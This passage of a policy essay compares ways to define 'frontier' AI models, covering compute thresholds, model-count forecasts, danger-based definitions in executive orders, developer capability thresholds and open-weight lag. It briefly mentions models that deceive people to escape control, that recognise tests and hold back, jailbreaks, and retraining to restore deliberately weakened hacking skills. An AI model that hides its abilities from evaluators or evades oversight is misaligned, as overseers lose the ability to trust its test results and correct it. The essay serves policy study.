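A compute test can also be relative. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database of more than 3,000 models, labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. Because the largest training runs keep growing, new models need more and more compute to qualify. Models keep the label once they have it, so GPT-4 is still labeled "frontier" even though much better models now exist. That is sensible for a historical database, but a regulator who wants to know which models are at the frontier today needs a rule that lets models lose the label.

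Another option is to set the threshold at a fixed fraction of the largest model's training compute. A common proposal is to include every model trained with at least a tenth of that compute. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that pace, compute grows tenfold in about 19 months, so this rule is somewhat more generous than the one-year limit on capability that Brundage and colleagues propose.

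A moving line can shift sharply because of a single training run. Suppose the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the line at 5 × 10^25. If one company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the line rises to 5 × 10^26, and the previous leader is now at the edge of the category although the model hasn't changed. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend in large training runs to make the line less sensitive to any one of them. The line could also stay fixed for a few months at a time, so that companies would know the rule when they start training. Neither remedy helps if the largest run is secret.

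### How many models are above the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would be above each line. They worked from the total supply of computing power down to individual models:

1. They assumed that the compute available for all AI work would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed outside forecast (3.4-fold) and the growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023 (6.3-fold), with three times as much weight on the forecast.
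2. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. In 2023, about 90% had gone to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
4. They drew models at random until each size group had used up its share, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and about the largest model's share of the total.

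The table gives their median forecast for the cumulative number of models at the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

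A compute threshold set relative to the largest model would capture a much steadier number of models than a fixed threshold. The median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute, with no upward trend through 2028. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and a relative threshold would come close to that without constant amendments.

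Kumar and Manning tested their method by using it to estimate the counts for 2020–2023, and the actual counts all fell within their ranges. This is limited evidence, because they had used data from the same years to build the method. Their estimate of 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, against 24 in Epoch's data, is a somewhat better test, though they had supplied the size of that year's largest model. The database leaves out obscure models, so the medians are probably too low. On the other hand, some of the models may never be sold in Europe, and the EU's rules would not apply to those.

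There doesn't seem to be a reliable public count for 2026 to compare with the forecast. Epoch AI had identified over 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 by June 2025, and had seen about two new ones a month during 2024. At that pace, there would be a little over 40 at the end of 2025 and around 66 at the end of 2026, which is below the forecast's median for each year but within its range. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that "tens of models" were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months, which fits the forecast's median increase of 32 during the year but doesn't confirm it. The Joint Research Centre study's forecast had a far wider range, from 25 to 2,007 models, across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

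Compute thresholds are hard to apply partly because developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch estimates it from available information, and considers its "confident" figures accurate only to within a factor of three either way. For "speculative" figures the factor is 30, so a model with a speculative estimate of 10^25 could be well below the EU's threshold or above the American one.

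### Reaching the same capability with less compute

The most common objection to a fixed compute threshold is that training methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. A level that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below both legal thresholds. If the largest runs keep growing 4.4-fold a year, they will be 85 times as large by then as they are today. A fixed threshold would then include models well behind the leading ones while still missing some that have the level of capability it was meant to catch.

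Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to study the newest and least understood models should raise it as the largest training runs grow. A regulator worried about a particular dangerous skill has reason to lower it, unless society has meanwhile become better at dealing with the danger. Heim and Koessler add that cheaper chips let more companies afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, which makes oversight more expensive, but don't make such a model any more capable. The Act mentions "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to amend the threshold, and Heim and Koessler suspect that its drafters may have confused these two effects.

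Distillation lets a developer reuse capability that someone else has paid to develop. For example, the developer of a teacher model with 0.9 trillion parameters, trained with just over 10^26 FLOP, could use it to train a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The student would learn from the teacher's predictions for every token.

| What the developer counts | Total (FLOP) | Above the line in |
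|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.8 × 10^24 | Neither |
| That plus running the teacher | 2.0 × 10^25 | The EU only |
| That plus training the teacher | 1.2 × 10^26 | The EU and the American states |

The second row follows the method that Erben and colleagues recommend. The Commission's guidelines are closer to the third. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission counts the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose at all. A strict rule like this is hard to apply if the teacher belongs to a competitor that won't disclose its training compute. Still, a student is normally less capable than its teacher, so overlooking it does little harm if the aim is to identify the most capable models. It is a bigger problem if the student has inherited a dangerous skill.

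Heavy post-training is a more serious problem for compute as a measure of the frontier, because it can improve even the best models. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Some of these methods use very little compute. For the open model Tülu 405B, one round of training on preferred and rejected answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original model's compute, and raised its average score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues warn that if companies stop training larger base models and keep improving old ones through post-training, capability could rise considerably while total compute barely changes.

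The training compute total excludes inference compute. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, for example, differed widely from one run to another, although the training compute was the same. No method of counting training compute can capture this difference. The omission may matter less for ranking models if all the leading developers use extra inference compute, since the model with the best training will often benefit from it too. But a developer that uses inference compute better could take the lead with a smaller training run.

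Some training runs are unknown outside the company. The developer can still apply the definition to itself, so the problem is mostly enforcement. Erben and colleagues suggest keeping a register of large computing clusters, requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, protecting whistleblowers, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, though this last measure works only on models that outsiders can test. They expect thorough verification to remain difficult without new laws or international agreements, and a model that its developer never releases would be the hardest to find.

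### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept many of these criticisms but think the criticisms address a use of compute that neither of them recommends. In their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold only has to notify the regulator, take some precautions and test the model more closely. The test results then determine which further safety measures the model needs. They compare this with environmental rules in the United States, where a certain concentration of a pollutant triggers a full risk assessment but doesn't determine its outcome. A first filter has to be cheap and available early, and capability tests are neither, so they belong in the second stage.

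Using the compute threshold as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that it covers too many models. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some testing and paperwork, and in the EU can then contest the classification. The answer is less convincing for models below the threshold, because the filter doesn't send them to the second stage. The EU can designate such a model anyway if the Commission learns about it. The American state measures define a frontier model by compute alone, so an efficient model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the category even if it is the most capable in the world.

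In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust. A year later, the Joint Research Centre study found that the link between pre-training compute and capability had already weakened, but it still described training compute as the best proxy available before deployment.

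## Defining the frontier by danger, and the case against the term

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for capability, and they care about capability largely because of the harm it makes possible. Defining frontier models by that harm is more direct. If some developers owe the public extra testing and security because their models could help someone cause a disaster, the category should consist of those models.

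Suppose one company trains a huge model that writes and translates very well but is bad at hacking, and another trains a much cheaper model that breaks into computers better than most professionals. A compute threshold may burden the first company and miss the second. A danger-based definition would cover the second model and leave out the first, at least in theory. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* identifies the main advantage of a risk-based definition as its ability to exclude models that are highly capable but demonstrably low-risk. A model's danger also lasts longer than its lead over competitors. A model that can guide an amateur through making a weapon can still do so after a dozen better models have come out, and it remains a problem until defences improve.

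### What "could" means

The best-known definition of this kind comes from Anderljung and colleagues, who define frontier models as advanced foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put public safety at severe risk. By this they mean significant physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, through misuse or by accident. Their examples include a model that lets a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, and one that evades human control by deceiving people. They admit that it isn't clear where "sufficiently dangerous" begins.

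The word "could" lets the definition include models that have not been proven dangerous. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought the models then in use did not yet appear to have dangerous abilities, so a definition that required proven danger would have covered none of them. Many of the precautions they proposed, such as assessing risks before release, also have to happen before anyone knows what a model can do.

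The drawback is that someone has to decide which untested models could be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models that advance the state of the art, and using very large training runs to identify them. So although the reason for regulating is danger, regulators would in practice select models by how they compare with existing ones and how much compute their training used. Anderljung and colleagues expected this to change once testers had found some models with dangerous abilities. Regulators could then recognise the kind of training run that produces such abilities, even when the resulting model was no longer among the best.

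### Danger in two American executive orders

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the term "dual-use foundation model" and defined it by danger. The definition covered models with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. The model also had to perform very well at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, or be one that "could be easily modified" to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful automated hacking, and escaping human oversight through deception. The order's "could" is narrower than Anderljung's because it covers only abilities that someone could bring out with a little extra work, not those a model might merely turn out to have.

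The order gave no test or score for applying this definition, so a company could hardly have known whether its model was covered. The order therefore directed the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions and set a second definition for the meantime. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, the reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Compute was the only test for general-purpose models, so a model that excelled at hacking could meet the first definition while its developer had nothing to report.

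The compute threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, so a model trained only on gene sequences could cross it fairly easily. Such a model would probably not meet the danger-based definition, which requires broad data and many uses, so the cruder compute-based definition covered a danger that the more principled one left out.

Another part of the order inferred danger from compute. It called for rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Until the Department of Commerce defined which models qualified, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster reaches 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

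President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the 10^26 figure remained in state measures. Federal policy addressed danger again on 2 June 2026 with *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision. The order doesn't mention training compute, parameters or a comparison with other models, and its wording doesn't require a covered model to be general-purpose. It comes close to defining the frontier by danger alone, although it considers only one kind of danger.

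Outsiders don't know where the line is. The order leaves the term undefined, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in July. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finalised its testing framework in August but not published it. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question. Developers can choose whether to give the government early access to a model, but they can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. The agency may not even tell them about it, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

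Some secrecy makes sense because a published hacking benchmark would show attackers what the government thinks models can do, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. But companies can't plan for a secret threshold, and letting them plan is the main advantage of a compute threshold.

### Thresholds for compute, capability and risk

Developers also need their own rules for deciding when a model requires more protection. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold and gives each a different function. The examples in the table are illustrative.

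| Threshold | Example | When a developer can check it | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training takes more than 10^25 FLOP | Before training | Selects models for closer examination |
| Capability | The model can help a beginner make a known weapon | After testing | Triggers extra safety measures |
| Risk | The yearly chance of a catastrophic attack rises by more than 1 in 1,000 | Only through an uncertain estimate | Helps to decide where the capability threshold should be |

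Other industries often use risk thresholds directly. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Aviation has decades of flights to learn from, but there is no comparable record of weapons made with the help of AI.

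The lack of data makes a large difference to the calculation. Suppose a government will accept a model that adds at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a catastrophic attack, and that 50 groups a year would attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 1 in 50,000. If there are really 500 such groups, the limit is about 1 in 500,000, so a tenfold error in one guess changes the answer tenfold. The government still has to work out how skilled a model must be to raise a group's chances by that much.

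For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates of risk.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses capability thresholds. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

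Such thresholds sort models that a company already considers advanced enough to test, so they don't determine what counts as a frontier model. A model that reaches none of them may still be the best in the world. The company also writes and applies the thresholds itself, and can revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

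There has been a fair amount of agreement about which dangers to test for. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, found that the frameworks Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had at the time all covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously. Some also addressed persuasion and, to a lesser extent, deception.

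### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as "the same underlying model". As with version 5, anyone can use the more heavily safeguarded Fable, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Anyone defining the frontier by danger therefore has to decide whether the definition applies to the model or to the whole system a customer uses.

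The 2023 order applied to AI models, which it defined as components of information systems. It defined an AI system much more broadly, as any software, hardware or tool that operates at least partly using AI. Its danger-based definition covered models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards". Under that wording, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would have the same status, regardless of Fable's filters.

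There are good reasons to keep a model in the category despite its safeguards. Safeguards can fail, thieves can copy the weights, and the company can loosen the restrictions, as it does for Mythos customers. The Federal Register text also warns that publishing a model's weights may let people remove its safeguards. Most importantly, if safeguards took a model out of the category, its developer would no longer have to show that they work.

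The argument for judging the system is that attackers can use only the abilities they can reach. Anthropic set Fable 5.1's filters cautiously enough to block some harmless requests, and it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had introduced Fable 5 as "a Mythos-class model that we've made safe for general use". If that description is right, treating Fable as just as dangerous as Mythos ignores most of what the safeguards achieve.

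Systems can also make an ability available to more people. Only vetted users had direct access to Mythos 5.1, but it also powered Claude Security, a product available to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Anyone who tested only Fable, or counted only the customers with direct access to Mythos, would overlook this product.

The definition can apply to the model and still account for all of this. The model's abilities would determine whether the developer must test and protect it, and the safeguards on each product would determine who may use that product and for what.

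### What tests can miss

Capability tests need a trained model, so before any results are in, developers have to decide how well to protect the weights and which staff may use early versions. A company that waits for proof of danger before taking precautions will have handled the model carelessly when it knew least about it.

Testing is also much better at revealing an ability than at ruling one out. A working attack shows that a model can write one, but a failed attempt may mean that the testers prompted the model badly or gave it the wrong tools, or that the model recognised the test and held back. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Tests can therefore give good grounds for including a model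 in a danger-based category but only weak grounds for leaving it out.

Even good test results can be hard to interpret. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the models' system card, quotes an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second reported that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were.

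These results suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time but can't replace their judgement. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company knew what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. He disagreed with Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached a threshold for automated AI research, and pointed to METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company about 1.9-fold. When a threshold has no number attached, informed people can disagree about whether the same evidence shows that a model has reached it.

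A cautious regulator could use the word "could" in the definition to include every model that might be dangerous. Nobody can rule out danger in a new model that outperforms all earlier ones, so the category would contain at least the most capable models, and the danger-based definition would differ little from a comparative one.

Anderljung and colleagues' definition covers only foundation models, so it excludes narrow models even when they are dangerous. They describe an experiment in which researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be at least as deadly. This system is not a frontier model under their definition, but a foundation model that someone could adapt to an equally dangerous narrow use would be. They reason that people who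 build a dangerous narrow tool intend the harm or can at least foresee it, so more targeted laws can deal with them.

That is a sensible division of labour, but it means the definition isn't based only on capacity for harm. Raman and colleagues warn that focusing on advanced capabilities neglects the harm that current models may do in combination with smaller, specialised tools. If danger were the only test, a toxicity predictor that can't write a sentence would be a frontier model, which is far from what the term ordinarily means.

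### Objections to the word "frontier"

Some critics object to the term itself, however it is defined. Koessler and colleagues cite Gina Helfrich's 2024 paper on the term's harms for the accusation that "frontier AI" promotes a specific worldview. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the critics' position that "frontier AI" is hype about something hypothetical, and that it draws attention away from the harm AI does now and towards "existential risk", the possibility of a catastrophe for humanity as a whole.

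The claim that the dangers are hypothetical was fair in 2023, when even Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models in use lacked dangerous abilities, but it is much weaker now. Since then, Claude Mythos Preview has found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems, and Anthropic has judged that a later model could help people with basic training to make known weapons. The complaint about attention is stronger. A hiring system that rejects applicants because of their race can do serious harm with modest technology, and none of the definitions of a frontier model would single it out. Raman and colleagues use the word "frontier", but they want thresholds to cover large-scale discrimination as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

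"Frontier" is also useful in advertising. Yacine Jernite discussed it in a 2026 talk as a communication and market label. For example, the first paragraph of Anthropic's system card for version 5.1, a document mostly about safety, says that the model "advances the frontier in coding, knowledge work, and problem-solving". A company has little to lose by using the term, because it implies that a product is the best on the market even as it places the product in a legal category for hazards.

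The word also implies that progress has one direction. Ravindran and colleagues reply that the "frontier of AI" can just as well be the smallest model that does the job. They use the idea of a Pareto frontier, here the set of models that no other model outperforms without using more computing resources. A small, efficient model can be on this frontier alongside the largest ones. A hospital with a limited budget may find this sense of the word more useful than a ranking of the most capable models.

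Defenders of the term can reply that a small class of models needs closer testing and that the class has to be called something. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that nobody can enforce or obey a rule without a way to tell which products it covers. If the category is vague, some companies will spend money on precautions the rule doesn't require, and others will break it without meaning to. This is a good argument for defining the category, but not for calling it "frontier". American and European lawmakers have also used "dual-use foundation model", "covered model" and "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which are clumsier names but sound less like praise.

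The term "frontier" fits best when the concern is that regulators don't understand a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that a law could separate models that regulators understand from models they don't, much as American chemicals law treats any substance missing from an official list as new. A model would stop being a frontier model once regulators knew its abilities and risks well enough. Some models would still be dangerous then and would need rules under another name. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, may be both a frontier model and a dangerous one today, but in a few years it may only be dangerous.

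## Which models each definition includes

People often call models "frontier" without a formal test. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, May 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, lists seven, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The list seems to contain the best model that each well-known laboratory had on general sale. It leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that Epoch AI scored at 152, above GPT-5.

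The table below applies five formal tests to eight cases as of early December 2026. Six of the cases are current general-purpose models. The drug-discovery system that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules is the example of a specialised scientific model, and Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, which Epoch AI lists as unreleased, is the example of a research model.

Both comparative tests currently have the same bar. Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153 on Epoch's index, was the state of the art a year ago and is the best model to have been out for twelve months. The bar rises to 154 on 11 December, the first anniversary of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro. (Read strictly, the Forum's wording would skip a model that its developer withdrew within a year. Without Gemini 3 Pro the bar would fall to GPT-5's 150, and no answer in the table would change.)

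The danger column uses Anderljung and colleagues' definition, which covers models that could have dangerous abilities. It includes a model if that model or its predecessors have shown signs of such an ability. It also includes a model that has recently moved ahead of all others, because nobody can yet rule out that such a model is dangerous.

| Model | Forum's test | At most a year behind | Above 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Above 10^26 FLOP (US states) | Could be dangerous |
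|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes: 174 against a bar of 153 | Yes | Unknown, probably yes | Unknown | Yes: Anthropic judged that version 5.1 could help make known weapons |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes: led a major index in October | Yes | Unknown, probably yes | Unknown | Probably: a recent leader |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes: in the top two on Epoch's index | Yes | Unknown, probably yes | Unknown | Probably: GPT-5.5 was already a strong hacker |
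| GPT-6.2 Sol | Almost certainly: an earlier Sol scored 162 | Almost certainly | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes: about three months behind | Yes | Probably: takes 16 trillion tokens | Probably not: takes 160 trillion | Probably: its developer chose to weaken its hacking |
| Amazon Ergo | Yes: about six months behind | Yes | Unknown: takes 30 trillion tokens | Probably not: takes 300 trillion | Unclear |
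| Drug-discovery system | No: too narrow | No: too narrow | No: too narrow | No: too narrow | Only if narrow models count |
| AI Co-Mathematician | Unknown: no score | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The comparative tests clearly classify nearly every model that outsiders can use, but the compute tests clearly classify hardly any, because only the developers know the compute figures.

### How far open-weight models trail

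Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo are open-weight models, and both are behind the best closed models. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two ways to measure how far behind a model is. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leaders were at the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level, so it has to be forecast. The one-year test uses the backward-looking gap.

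The latest measurement of the gap between open-weight and proprietary models is from 3 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched or beaten its score. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind, level with Claude Fable 5.

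A lag measured this way grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Launch-day figures therefore understate how far behind open-weight models are on an average day.

Epoch AI avoids this by averaging. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study covering 2023 to 2025. Epoch re-estimates the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and its rule is generous because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in only 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight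 model to have the higher central score, the lag was six months. That is probably closer to what most people mean by "behind", since the average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that the gap had narrowed to five points by September, and estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on task length. Raschka's figure of 93 days is weak evidence that the lag has halved since the spring. His rule resembles Epoch's stricter one, but he used a different index and measured on a single day, a month after a strong release.

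Which models a definition includes depends at least as much on the choice of benchmarks as on the rule. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 points and ranked fourth on version 4.3.2 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Franzen (2026) reported on 24 October, in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, that it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5, on which Kimi scored 46 and GPT-6 Astra 57. The change of version widened the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed model from 3 points to 12.

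Points on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but the order of the two models also reversed. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of version 5's weight, and Epoch has found that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. The new version also changed the mix of subjects, so private questions may not be the only cause.

None of this affects the table, because every estimate is well under a year. Only the stricter Seoul wording would exclude both models.

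### Cheap models that match older flagships

GPT-6.2 Sol is the cheaper counterpart to GPT-6.2 Astra. Its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' new index in October, two points behind GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship. The even older GPT-5.6 Sol has a score of 162 on Epoch's index, as Lee reported, which is nine points above the threshold. GPT-6.2 Sol would have to be much worse than either of these older Sol models to fail the comparative tests.

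A newer model from Google's smaller line also outscores an older flagship. Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, scores 156, three points more than Gemini 3 Pro, which came out six months earlier.

The comparative tests don't measure size or price, so they include a cheap model whenever they would include an equally good expensive one. That seems right for an audit, since a cheap model can do as much harm per user and will probably have more users. Under a compute test, the two models could have different legal status. If OpenAI distilled Sol from a larger model, Sol's status would also depend on whether the law counts the compute used to train that model. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how it trained Sol and how much compute it used.

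### Models with undisclosed compute

The four closed models in the table don't seem to have public compute estimates. Epoch AI's data to May 2026 has none for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either. The "probably yes" entries are based on Epoch's estimates for older, weaker models from the same companies, which are 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5. Epoch rates the GPT-5 figure as speculative, so the true total could be anywhere from 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

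The American threshold is even harder for outsiders to apply. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26, and projected that around 30 models would be above it by the start of 2027. Some of the four closed models very likely exceed the threshold, but outsiders can't tell which.

Training compute is easier to estimate when a model's weights are open, because anyone can see how large the model is. The only other figure needed for the 6ND formula is the number of training tokens. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2. The formula then gives 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as Epoch's estimate.

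For Kimi K3.1 Pro one of the two numbers is missing. The Kimi launch post describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active parameters, but Moonshot did not disclose its chips, training tokens or chip-hours, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explainer on how the company trained it. The result depends on the missing number:

| Assumed training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
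|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion, as for Kimi K2 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Just below |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 160 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | Yes, and at the American line |

The middle row is the most plausible. Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5 implies about 30 trillion training tokens if that model was the same size as Kimi K2, and a larger model would normally get at least as much data. Even in the first row, the extra post-training could easily push total compute over the European threshold. Reaching the American threshold through pre-training would take ten times as much data as Kimi K2 had.

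Ergo is a closer call. The label on Raschka's link to its architecture gives 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. At that size, pre-training passes 10^25 FLOP at about 30 trillion tokens. That is a plausible amount for a model of this kind, but nobody outside Amazon can be sure Ergo was trained on that much.

Epoch AI's data includes no compute estimate or capability score for AI Co-Mathematician, which may not be a new model. If Google DeepMind built it by adding software to an existing Gemini model, it would count as that Gemini model under a compute test but could rank separately under a test that covers whole systems.

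### A large model overtaken by a small one

xAI's Grok 4 is the clearest case of a model that is large but no longer impressive. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and scores it at 147. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24, less than one-eightieth of the compute. The Grok figure is speculative, but even a thirtieth of it would be above the European threshold.

Grok 4 was about level with the best models when it came out in July 2025. Newer models have since surpassed it, and it now fails both comparative tests by six points. If the central estimate is right, it still counts as a frontier model under the American state measures, while Kimi K2.5 never did. In Epoch's historical statistics, a model like Grok 4 keeps the frontier label permanently.

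Including Grok 4 does little harm because most of the duties apply before or around release. Leaving out Kimi K2.5 could matter more. In January 2026 it was better than Grok 4 and anyone could download it, but an American regulator relying on the threshold would have had no reason to examine it.

### Open weights and hacking

Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026). The company evidently thought the original ability was dangerous. Weakening an ability doesn't remove it, though, and anyone with the weights can try to restore it through further training. President Biden's 2023 order allowed for such changes, but the present American compute thresholds don't.

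Kimi K3.1 Pro leads open-weight models in general ability, but not necessarily in hacking. The best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber skills in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag of open-weight models at six to seven months. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

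A model some months behind the frontier can still do harm. In a study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

### Missing facts and different purposes

Developers could resolve many of the "unknown" entries without publishing exact compute totals. They would only need to say whether a model's total is below 10^25 FLOP, between 10^25 and 10^26, or above 10^26, and whether it includes reinforcement learning, synthetic data and any teacher model. This would tell competitors very little. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the number of training tokens alone would nearly settle whether the European definition includes it.

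Someone would also have to run a standard set of benchmarks under fixed conditions on AI Co-Mathematician and other unreleased models. The results could stay confidential. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see non-public information, including how a company allocates its compute, and to publish only their conclusions. The danger test requires results for the finished model. For models with open weights, it also requires results after testers have tried to restore whatever the developer removed.

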